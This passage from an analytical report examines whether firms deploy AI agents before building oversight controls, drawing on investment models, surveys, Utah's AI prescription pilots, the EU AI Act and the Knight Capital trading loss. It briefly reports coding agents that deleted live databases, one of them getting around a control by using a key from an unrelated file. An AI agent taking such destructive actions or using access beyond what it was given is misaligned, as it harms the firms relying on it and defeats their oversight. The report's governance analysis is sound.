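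If the company hires the consultants now, it can expect to save $120,000 a month, or $1.44 million over the year, which leaves $440,000 after the fee. If it waits, it will hire them only if the higher figure is right. It would then save $2.2 million over the remaining 11 months, or $1.2 million after the fee. The higher figure has a 50% chance of being right, so waiting is worth $600,000 on average. That is $160,000 more than hiring now, even though the company goes without the extra protection for a month.

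This supports delaying some controls, but not launching without any. The company postpones only 40% of its budget and has basic controls in place throughout. The equivalent for the retailer would be to launch the refund agent with a payment cap and an audit log, and decide later whether it needs an expensive monitoring system.

The example also assumes that one month is enough to tell whether the agent is safe, which is unrealistic when accidents are rare. Suppose a retailer thinks its agent is equally likely to be safe, with a 0.5% chance of a serious accident each month, or dangerous, with a 5% chance. Six months without an accident would lower the probability that the agent is dangerous only from 50% to 43%.

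Firms can sometimes get the information without waiting for their own losses. In another version of the example, other companies share their experience, so the security chief can predict the right figure with 85% accuracy. Using that prediction is worth $646,000, which is more than waiting is worth. Similarly, a firm that reads about the deletion of PocketOS's database can immediately check its own machines for forgotten credentials.

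Some controls also produce information. *Real Options Models for Proactive Uncertainty-Reducing Mitigations* argues that firms can resolve uncertainty by putting protective measures in place early, as well as by waiting. Monitoring, for example, shows how often an agent makes mistakes, so a firm that postpones monitoring until it knows more about its agent delays its main way of learning about it.

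### How many controls can wait?

*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender who faces 25 possible threats. The defender knows what each defence costs but is unsure which attacks are cheapest to carry out. The attacker knows, and uses the cheapest one available as long as it is profitable. The table compares a defender who must build all its defences at the start with one who can add defences after seeing attacks.

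| Uncertainty about attacks | Defences if all must come at the start | Initial defences if more can follow | Rounds with an attack if more can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 9 | 6% |
| High | 0 | 7 | 16% |
| Very high | 0 | 3 | 33% |

Under moderate uncertainty, a defender who can add defences later starts with nine instead of 12. This defender suffers more attacks but wastes less money on threats that never appear, so the return on security spending is 53% instead of 31%. Some early under-investment can therefore be sensible even if the defender bears all the losses.

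But that defender always starts with some protection, and even under very high uncertainty the best plan begins with three defences. Each attack also costs the defender a fairly small $25,000, against an asset worth $1 million, and Böhme and Moore point out that the model leaves out costs to the public.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) gives a stronger argument for learning from attacks. Its defender starts without knowing any of the system's weaknesses, and after each attack gradually moves money towards the routes the attacker used. The paper proves that, over enough rounds, this does almost as well as the best fixed defence planned in advance with complete knowledge.

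The proof assumes that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can observe previous attacks, and that money can move between defences without penalty. A refund agent with a low daily cap and a good audit log comes close to meeting these conditions. A coding agent that can delete a company's only database violates the first, because the company may not survive to learn from the attack. A firm without logs fails the second, because it can't tell which route to defend.

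Both models are about attackers, who adapt to what the defender does. An agent that makes a mistake isn't deliberately looking for the weakest control, so its mistakes may be easier to learn from. But an agent that keeps trying to finish a task can also get around a control, as PocketOS's agent did when it used a key from an unrelated file.

Firms often put off security spending until they suffer a major breach. Gordon and colleagues studied breaches at Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase, and found that companies sharply increased security spending immediately afterwards. After its 2013 breach, Target said it would speed up a planned investment of about $100 million in chip-enabled cards and card readers. Target already knew about that control, so uncertainty over what to buy can't fully explain the delay.

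### What happened in hospitals

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) is the most direct test of early against late spending. It compared investments that American healthcare organisations made before a security failure with those they made in response to one. It covered 2,386 organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*.

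Kwon and Johnson estimated how the rate of failures changed with each kind of investment, using a Cox proportional hazard model that accounted for differences such as an organisation's size and whether it was a teaching institution. In a version that valued security controls in dollars, each extra unit of proactive investment was associated with a failure rate about 4% lower. The estimate for reactive investment was 0.2%, too small to distinguish from zero.

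This is evidence for acting early, but if the two estimates are independent, the difference between them falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Organisations that invest after a breach may also have been weaker to begin with. Kwon and Johnson adjusted for how organisations select themselves into each group, but the adjustment may not fully account for this.

The controls were familiar products such as firewalls, antivirus software and encryption, so hospitals had a good idea of what to buy. This may explain why early spending worked well for them, although the theoretical models favour some delay when threats are uncertain. The result probably applies better to controls on an agent's access rights than to newer tools for detecting odd behaviour. The investments also did more to prevent external failures than internal ones, according to Temple University's summary,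 and an agent's mistake is closer to an internal failure.

This study also counts controls as "proactive" if a firm adds them before a failure, even if the agent is already deployed. If the retailer launches its agent in March and adds alarms in May, before anything has gone wrong, the alarms count as proactive. The study therefore suggests that firms shouldn't wait for an accident before adding controls, but it can't show that they should have every control at launch.

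Buying a control also does not mean that staff use it properly. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) argue that some healthcare organisations adopt security practices more for show than for use, and that this affects how much they benefit. The dollar value of installed controls does not measure that difference.

### Pressure from executives and rivals

Firms may not weigh earnings and losses as fairly as the simple choice assumed. Gordon (2007), in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, told the US Congress that most executives would rather increase profits by raising revenue than by cutting costs, partly because the stock market rewards growth. Security projects, which save costs rather than raise revenue, therefore start at a disadvantage when they compete for funding.

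In the example, the agent's $50,000 appears in the accounts every month, but the $18,000 of losses that the controls prevent does not. There is also an 89% chance that nothing serious happens in the first six months, so most managers who launch early will appear to have made the right decision, even at firms where the risk was too high.

Competition can push firms to launch even when they gain nothing overall. Suppose $20,000 of the agent's monthly earnings comes from lower costs and $30,000 comes from customers who leave a rival with slower refunds. If both retailers launch without controls, neither wins customers from the other, and each retailer's $20,000 saving only covers its expected losses, so they would do just as well if both waited. But if only one launches, it takes $30,000 a month from the other, so each has a reason to launch whatever the other does.

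Another reason to move quickly, according to Anderson, is that software markets often reward the first company to attract many users, which makes it rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". This applies more to companies that sell agents than to the retailer, whose customers don't benefit when other people use the same refund agent. It may help explain why suppliers make agents easy to connect and leave buyers to restrict what the agents can access.

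In the EY survey, 47% of decision-makers knew that their organisation had bypassed governance to deploy AI faster, which is some direct evidence of pressure. But many firms also slow down. In AvePoint's survey of 750 enterprise leaders, 86% said concerns about data security and management had delayed AI agents, according to Security Buzz's *AvePoint Report Finds AI Adoption Outpacing Enterprise Oversight*. Delays to generative AI projects averaged nearly six months.

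These delays don't prove that firms waited until their controls were ready. In the same survey, 88.4% of respondents reported an agent-related security incident in the past year, so at least 74% reported both a delay and an incident. Some may have delayed one agent after an incident with another. AvePoint sells data-governance software, so it benefits when firms see poor governance as an obstacle to deployment.

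A survey of 1,878 IT and security practitioners by the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, also suggests that some firms are cautious about adopting agents. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* reports that 43% gave a lack of proper risk and security controls as a reason not to adopt agentic AI. This was the most common reason, followed by difficult system integration at 38%. Only 38% said their organisations had at least partially adopted agentic AI. Surveys that cover only firms already running agents leave out those that held back, which can make deploying before building controls look more common than it is.

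The Ponemon survey also suggests that some executives launch early because they wrongly believe the controls already exist. In the survey, 65% of top executives said their organisation had tools or processes to respond to data leaks and prompt injection, compared with 35% of staff and technicians. The gap may also exist because some staff don't know about tools that another team runs.

### Agents the security team never approved

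Sometimes an employee or a business unit starts using an agent without asking the security team, so the firm never decides whether to deploy or build controls first. The incentives are then even more lopsided than in the example. An agent that saves a marketing manager five hours a week benefits that manager directly, while the firm and its customers bear nearly all the expected losses. The manager may deploy it even if the firm would be better off waiting.

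Starting an agent takes little technical skill. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) reports that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies had active agents built with its simplified tools in November 2025. The figure comes from Microsoft's usage records, so it doesn't depend on what executives remember. But an agent in production needed only one use in 28 days to count as active. Security teams may also have approved many of these agents.

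The best-known figure on unsanctioned agents is much weaker evidence. Microsoft reports that 29% of employees have used them for work, but according to a footnote to the original post, the survey covered more than 1,700 data security professionals, who don't represent employees in general. Microsoft's press release presents the figure as employees' own reports, but respondents may have been estimating their colleagues' behaviour rather than describing their own.

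Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* found that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and 51% did so every week. Common uses included drafting messages and reports, which doesn't require an agent. Employees might also use unapproved agents as chatbots become able to act, but the survey doesn't measure that.

AvePoint's survey suggests that some firms can't decide when to add controls to certain agents because they don't know those agents exist. In the survey, 21.1% of respondents could not tell whether employees were using unsanctioned tools to create agents.

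Unsanctioned agents explain why firms lack inventories and owners for their agents better than they explain why official projects lack controls. Someone with authority normally has to give a refund agent access to the payment system. Replit and Amazon also knew they had deployed agents. Replit sold its agent openly, and Amazon's engineers were using the company's own coding agent when an AWS service failed.

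### Tools that are themselves new

A firm that is willing to pay for oversight may still struggle to find it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorted published research into 28 combinations of the part of an agent under attack and the attack's timescale, and found no defences for seven of them. Such gaps may excuse a firm for lacking some defences, for example against an attack that hides in an agent's memory for weeks, but they don't excuse a missing spending cap or Railway's failure to apply its website's 48-hour delay to the API.

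If nobody sells a good way to control a particular kind of access, a firm can withhold that access and still deploy the agent. The lack of a tool therefore does not by itself determine whether a firm deploys before it has the controls it needs. The retailer could let its agent read complaints and draft refunds for years without having a way to supervise payments.

### Learning by use

The best argument for deploying first is that small, reversible uses teach a firm what it needs to control. Suppose the retailer lets its agent draft 1,000 refunds on real complaints, and clerks check each draft before sending money. They correct 40 drafts, 30 of them because the agent mistook damaged packaging for a damaged product. The retailer now knows that a person should check complaints that include photographs. Without the trial, it might have required approval only for large refunds and missed most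 of the errors.

Some careful organisations deploy agents once they have the controls their initial use requires, and build the rest later. Singapore's GovTech limited its coding agents to low-risk systems while it built central monitoring, and several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed started with their own employees as users. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) recommends starting with bounded tasks that have approval gates and a way to undo mistakes, then giving agents more autonomy only when the controls justify it.

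A trial is much better at revealing common mistakes than rare ones. The 1,000 drafts are enough to detect a 4% error rate, but they have only about a 1% chance of including a failure that happens once in 100,000 refunds. For rare disasters, a firm has to rely on deliberate tests, lessons from other companies' accidents and limits on the worst possible loss.

Firms can also learn without exposing customers to mistakes. Johnson argues in Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that preventive work teaches organisations about themselves, because they have to look for their own weak points. The retailer could run its agent on last year's complaints and compare its decisions with the clerks' decisions. That wouldn't show how customers respond to the agent or try to trick it, so some live use would still be valuable.

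The main reply is that firms tend to widen access before they add controls. Respondents to AvePoint's survey estimated that agents were involved in 26.6% of work processes a year earlier and 39.1% at the time of the survey, and they expected 54.8% a year later. The share who couldn't tell whether staff used unsanctioned generative AI tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6%. AI use appears to be growing while firms lose track of some of it.

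An agent used in more processes doesn't necessarily have more dangerous access, since it might only draft text in each one. VentureBeat's August survey suggested that some firms may be growing more cautious. The evidence shows that wider use is common, but not how often firms widen access without adding controls.

Expanding an agent's powers even once, early on, can cancel the benefit of launching before the controls are built. In the original example, suppose the firm gives its agent new powers after three months, and expected losses rise from $20,000 to $80,000 a month. The firm has gained $90,000 by then, but it loses $30,000 in each of the next three months, which cancels the gain. The early launch would be worthwhile only if the firm also earned more from the new powers.

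Delays can have a similar effect. Engineers who launch an agent may move on to other work and leave its controls unfinished. If the controls arrive more than 16 months after launch, the firm does worse than if it had waited six months and launched with working controls. If outsiders bear half the losses, that threshold rises to almost 33 months, so the firm has much less reason to finish the controls on schedule.

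A firm that waits for accidents before adding controls may not notice the accidents. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* simulated organisations that pay for incident response only after incidents become frequent, severe or costly enough. It found a self-reinforcing loop that keeps managers from seeing the risks. Similarly, a retailer with no alarms for wrong refunds might notice few of them, conclude that its AI agent is reliable and decide not to buy alarms.

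### Telling a sensible sequence from neglect

A firm that chose to build some controls later should be able to produce a plan from before the launch. The plan would name the postponed controls, explain why the agent could run safely without them, and set a date or condition for adding each one. The retailer's plan might allow the agent to draft refunds without live alarms but not to send money until the alarms work. A plan written after an accident is much weaker evidence that the firm chose to postpone the controls.

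The agent should also have had enough oversight at launch for the firm to learn from the trial. If the retailer can't tell which refunds its agent got wrong last month, it has learned very little. Enough oversight normally means an audit log, a named owner who reads it, a tested way to stop the agent, and limits that keep the worst plausible loss small and reversible, including losses to customers.

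A firm that means to finish the postponed controls will also have reserved money and engineers for the work. It should be able to point to something it changed because of what it saw after deployment, such as the new rule for complaints with photographs.

The clearest evidence would come from comparing when the agent gained new powers with when the relevant controls began to work. If the retailer let the agent draft refunds from March but send them only after the alarms passed a test in June, it followed a sensible sequence. If the agent could send refunds from April, the retailer ignored its own condition for two months, even if nothing went wrong.

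## Do outside rules make firms build oversight first?

A rule is most likely to make a firm build oversight first when the firm needs permission to start. Utah's licensing rules block AI from prescribing medicine, so a company has to ask the state for an exemption, and the state can attach conditions. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla Health began using AI to issue new acne prescriptions there in October 2026, with three stages of physician review.

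Most firms need no such permission to deploy an agent. The EU has written broader rules but postponed the main duties for firms until December 2027 at the earliest. The best historical evidence comes from automated share trading. One firm lost over $460 million in 2012, even though a rule already required controls that should have limited the damage.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which a physician approves each AI prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards every day. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample until the pilot ends in October 2027. The AI can choose only from approved skin treatments and doesn't handle severe acne.

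The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter version. Two physicians must independently approve every prescription at first, and later reviews are weekly and then monthly. A company can apply to leave the first stage only if physicians agreed with the AI in at least 95% of cases and the AI never missed a hard stop, such as a pregnancy, that should have blocked the prescription or sent the patient to a person. The two accounts differ on the details, but in both, every prescription needs approval at first and the AI gets more freedom later.

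It makes sense to review fewer prescriptions as errors become rarer, because each review then prevents less harm. Suppose a review costs $10 and a wrong acne cream does $200 of harm on average. Reviewing every prescription is worthwhile if the AI is wrong more than 5% of the time. If the first stage shows an error rate of 1%, each review prevents only $2 of harm on average, and a sample is enough to check that the rate hasn't risen. Utah doesn't let Nolla's AI prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause birth defects. If an error with that drug did $100,000 of harm, reviewing every prescription would be worthwhile at any error rate above one in 10,000.

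A hundred patients are too few to prove much. An AI that physicians would agree with 92% of the time in the long run has about an 18% chance of scoring at least 95 out of 100. Even if 600 patients come through the first two stages without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as one in 200. The safety of the last stage therefore depends heavily on the restriction to mild treatments.

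Utah has already changed the terms of an earlier pilot to require more specific evidence. In that pilot, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions written by a clinician. It could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now it needs 250 for each group of medicines. Under the old terms, 240 renewals of a common drug and ten of a riskier one would have been enough for the AI to advance on both.

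Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, repeats an objection from medical researchers that staged designs make human review occasional instead of continuous. This matters most when errors are rare. If an AI handles 1,000 prescriptions in a month and one is dangerous, a 10% sample has only a 10% chance of including it. If ten are dangerous, the chance of finding at least one is about 65%. Sampling can show that an AI has become less reliable, but it can't protect each patient. Utah partly makes up for this by requiring companies to report severe adverse events within 24 hours, after which every prescription goes back to a physician for approval.

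The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires some controls that other firms added only after an accident. For example, Doctronic must keep test systems separate from live ones, which Replit began to do automatically after its agent deleted a live database. Doctronic must also report every month how often physicians agreed with the AI, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

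The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request handled by Doctronic's AI. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but because a person checked everything, that is weak evidence of what the AI would do alone. Outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse.

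The state was late with some of its own oversight. It entered the Doctronic agreement in January 2026, and in April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The pilot continued, and the board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the state before approval.

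Utah is a favourable case for outside rules because the state could refuse the exemption, whereas a retailer doesn't need anyone's permission to connect an agent to its payment system. Companies that volunteer for a supervised pilot are probably also more careful than average. But the state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot does not settle whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review.

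### What the EU will require

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act, published by the European Commission, covers firms that use "high-risk" AI systems, including agents in that category. A firm must assign oversight to trained people with enough authority, monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the firm has reason to believe that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately.

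The duties in Article 26 resemble four of the controls recommended for agents: approval gates, monitoring, audit logs and incident response. The article doesn't require firms to limit an agent's access to what its task needs or to retire its credentials, although weak access limits contributed to several of the best-documented failures.

Most agents will probably fall outside the Act's high-risk category. Chu points out that Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, doesn't include agents as such. Under Annex III, an agent's classification depends on its task. The list covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a machine.

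The retailer's refund agent would therefore probably be exempt, but an agent that ranked the retailer's job applicants would probably be covered. In one example, the European Commission classifies a system that matches jobseekers with vacancies as high-risk because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. The firm couldn't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, agents that supply data to a decision-making system count as part of one combined system, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

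This focus on sensitive uses leaves out much of the damage that agents are known to have caused. The coding agents at PocketOS and Replit deleted databases, but they weren't making hiring or lending decisions. Similar agents would probably be outside the high-risk rules even if their mistakes disrupted thousands of customers.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 26 requires firms to keep the logs they control. Both requirements would apply to an agent that ranks job applicants. The claim that no rule requires agents to keep logs is therefore too strong, though it is much closer to the truth for a refund agent or an ordinary coding agent, at least under the AI Act.

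The Act also leaves much of the log's content open. It sets a detailed minimum only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must show when each use began and ended and who verified the results. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or delegation to other agents. They also warn that the minimum retention period of six months may be too short to investigate an attack that builds slowly. A firm could keep its logs for the required period and still be unable to explain why its agent rejected an applicant.

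Human oversight is similarly open to interpretation. Chu argues that the Act has no way to decide which steps of a 30-step task must involve a person, or to require closer supervision of actions that are harder to reverse. An employer might have a manager approve the agent's final shortlist after the agent has already excluded most applicants at step four.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that suppliers of high-risk systems have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near-misses. If a manager stopped an agent just before it rejected every applicant over 50, the authorities might never hear of it, and other employers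 using the same agent would miss a useful warning.

### Why the delay matters

The EU has delayed most of these requirements. Those for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery now start on 2 August 2028. The EU left the dates of some other duties unchanged, and since August 2026 firms have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

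According to the law firm CMS, the EU postponed the rules because technical standards and guidance were late and member states were slow to set up authorities. The Act had entered into force in August 2024, so legislators had decided firms' duties long before the tools for checking compliance were ready. Pustozerova and colleagues report that the suppliers' duty to report serious incidents kept its original date of August 2026. That duty would therefore begin more than a year before the logs that would help explain an incident are required.

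The rules may even encourage firms to deploy early, because they treat older systems more leniently. Before the postponement, the Slovenian regulator AKOS explained in *High-risk AI systems* that the rules would cover systems already in use by 2 August 2026 only if their design later changed significantly. If that cut-off has moved with the start date, an employer that deploys a recruitment agent in November 2027 could avoid the duties until it significantly changed the agent's design, while one that waits until January 2028 would have to meet them at once. Agents change often, so the exemption might not last long.

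### Supervisors in finance

Banks and brokers already have supervisors who can inspect their controls. The EU relies on this in Article 26 of its AI Act, under which a financial institution meets the Act's monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial law.

FINRA, which regulates brokers in the United States, warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that AI agents might act without human approval, exceed their authority and take so many steps that their work becomes hard to audit. It suggested that brokers consider where a person should be involved and how to track an agent's actions. This guidance doesn't show how many brokers have such controls.

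In a review published in 2024, Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, found that nearly half of the 23 banks, insurers and other financial firms it examined lacked policies that considered consumer fairness or bias in AI. The review covered AI in general and predates most business use of agents, but it shows that firms with an active supervisor can still fall behind on governance.

There is little evidence on whether regulated industries control their agents better than others. In Gravitee's survey, the share of agents that nobody monitored varied only from 42% to 50% between industries. This suggests industry rules don't affect monitoring much, but regulated firms may use agents for riskier work or judge their own monitoring more strictly, which could hide an effect.

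### The market access rule and Knight Capital

Automated share trading is a useful comparison because firms gave software the power to act much faster than people could check it. Some American brokers let customers send orders to an exchange through the broker's connection without the broker checking them. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, adopted the market access rule. The rule required brokers to use automatic controls to block erroneous orders, and orders above preset credit or capital limits, before they reached the market.

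The rule came after the practice it was meant to control, but it meant brokers could no longer lawfully give customers unchecked access and plan to add the checks later. Most of its requirements took effect in July 2011.

About a year later, on 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, began using new software for routing orders. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy the software to one of eight servers. That server still contained code for a function Knight had stopped using years earlier, and incoming orders activated it. The old code kept sending orders to the market because it had no working check for whether a customer's order was complete.

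Knight's system made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC's order describes failures in several controls that firms also need for AI agents.

| Control | What went wrong at Knight |
|---|---|
| Automatic check before acting | Nothing at the last step compared the orders going out with the customer orders that had come in |
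| Limit on losses | The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but reaching it did not stop the trading |
| Review of changes | Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation |
| Monitoring | The main monitoring tool relied on staff to watch it and raised no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure |
| Incident response | Staff had no adequate procedures to follow, and made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked |

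Knight also missed an early warning. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't act on them.

In a survey, Knight could truthfully have said that it had a position limit and a monitoring tool, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. Railway had a similar gap when it had safeguards for deletions made on its website but not for those made through its API. In both cases, someone needed to test the control on the route the software used.

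The rule also required regular reviews of the controls and an annual certification by the chief executive. The SEC found that Knight's reviews were inadequate and that its 2012 certification didn't meet the rule's requirements. The reviews and certification therefore gave little protection, and the SEC identified the failures in detail only after the loss.

One disaster doesn't prove that the rule failed overall, since the public would rarely hear about errors that other brokers' limits stopped. A fair test would compare similar errors before and after 2011 and count how many the controls stopped.

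The risk of large losses should have given Knight a strong reason to build good controls. The SEC's $12 million penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost, so the threat of such a fine probably added little. Rules are easier to justify when outsiders bear the losses. But if its controls don't work, a firm still has to know that, and neither a fine nor a large potential loss guarantees that it will.

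### Working controls or paperwork?

Firms may respond to a rule by producing documents that don't change how anyone supervises an agent. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of a team that offers an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would include the reviewer's name, the conditions that trigger an intervention and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. According to the article, most mid-sized companies also have record-keeping policies but often can't prove that these cover their AI systems. This is a practitioner's judgement, but it fits EY's finding that nearly all large companies had an AI policy while about a quarter couldn't detect unauthorised agents.

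Kwon and Johnson found, in a study of American healthcare organisations, that early investment in security reduced failures less when organisations were under external pressure than when they invested voluntarily. Organisations that choose to invest may train their staff better or select controls that suit them. Compulsory controls may still help an organisation that would otherwise have bought none, even if it uses them badly.

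A regulator can reduce the problem by asking a firm to demonstrate its controls. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires a company to provide a version of its product that officials can test and attack before they approve a pilot. If the product uses generative AI, the company must also provide the test cases it used when trying to break the product. At the retailer, an inspector could submit a false £9,000 refund claim and see whether the approval gate stops it. This would take more expertise than reading a policy, and a single test could miss other weaknesses, but a firm would find it hard to hide a position limit that didn't stop orders.

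Rules can also delay agents that would have been useful and safe. Most applicants in Utah go through several rounds of revisions before approval, and two other newly added pilots hadn't begun when ASCO AI in Oncology reported on them in October 2026. Nolla argues that its service helps people who would otherwise wait a long time for treatment or go without it. If that is right, each month of review harms patients as well as the company.

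Once a pilot starts, Utah's stages delay the AI's independence more than they delay treatment. Patients in the first stage can still get a prescription if a physician approves it, and the main burden on the company is paying for each review. Requiring proof that the AI works before it treats anyone would leave those patients waiting and give the state less evidence about how it works in practice. The same approval process would be wasteful for an agent that only drafts letters for staff to check, since the firm would be paying for a second review of letters the agent can't send.
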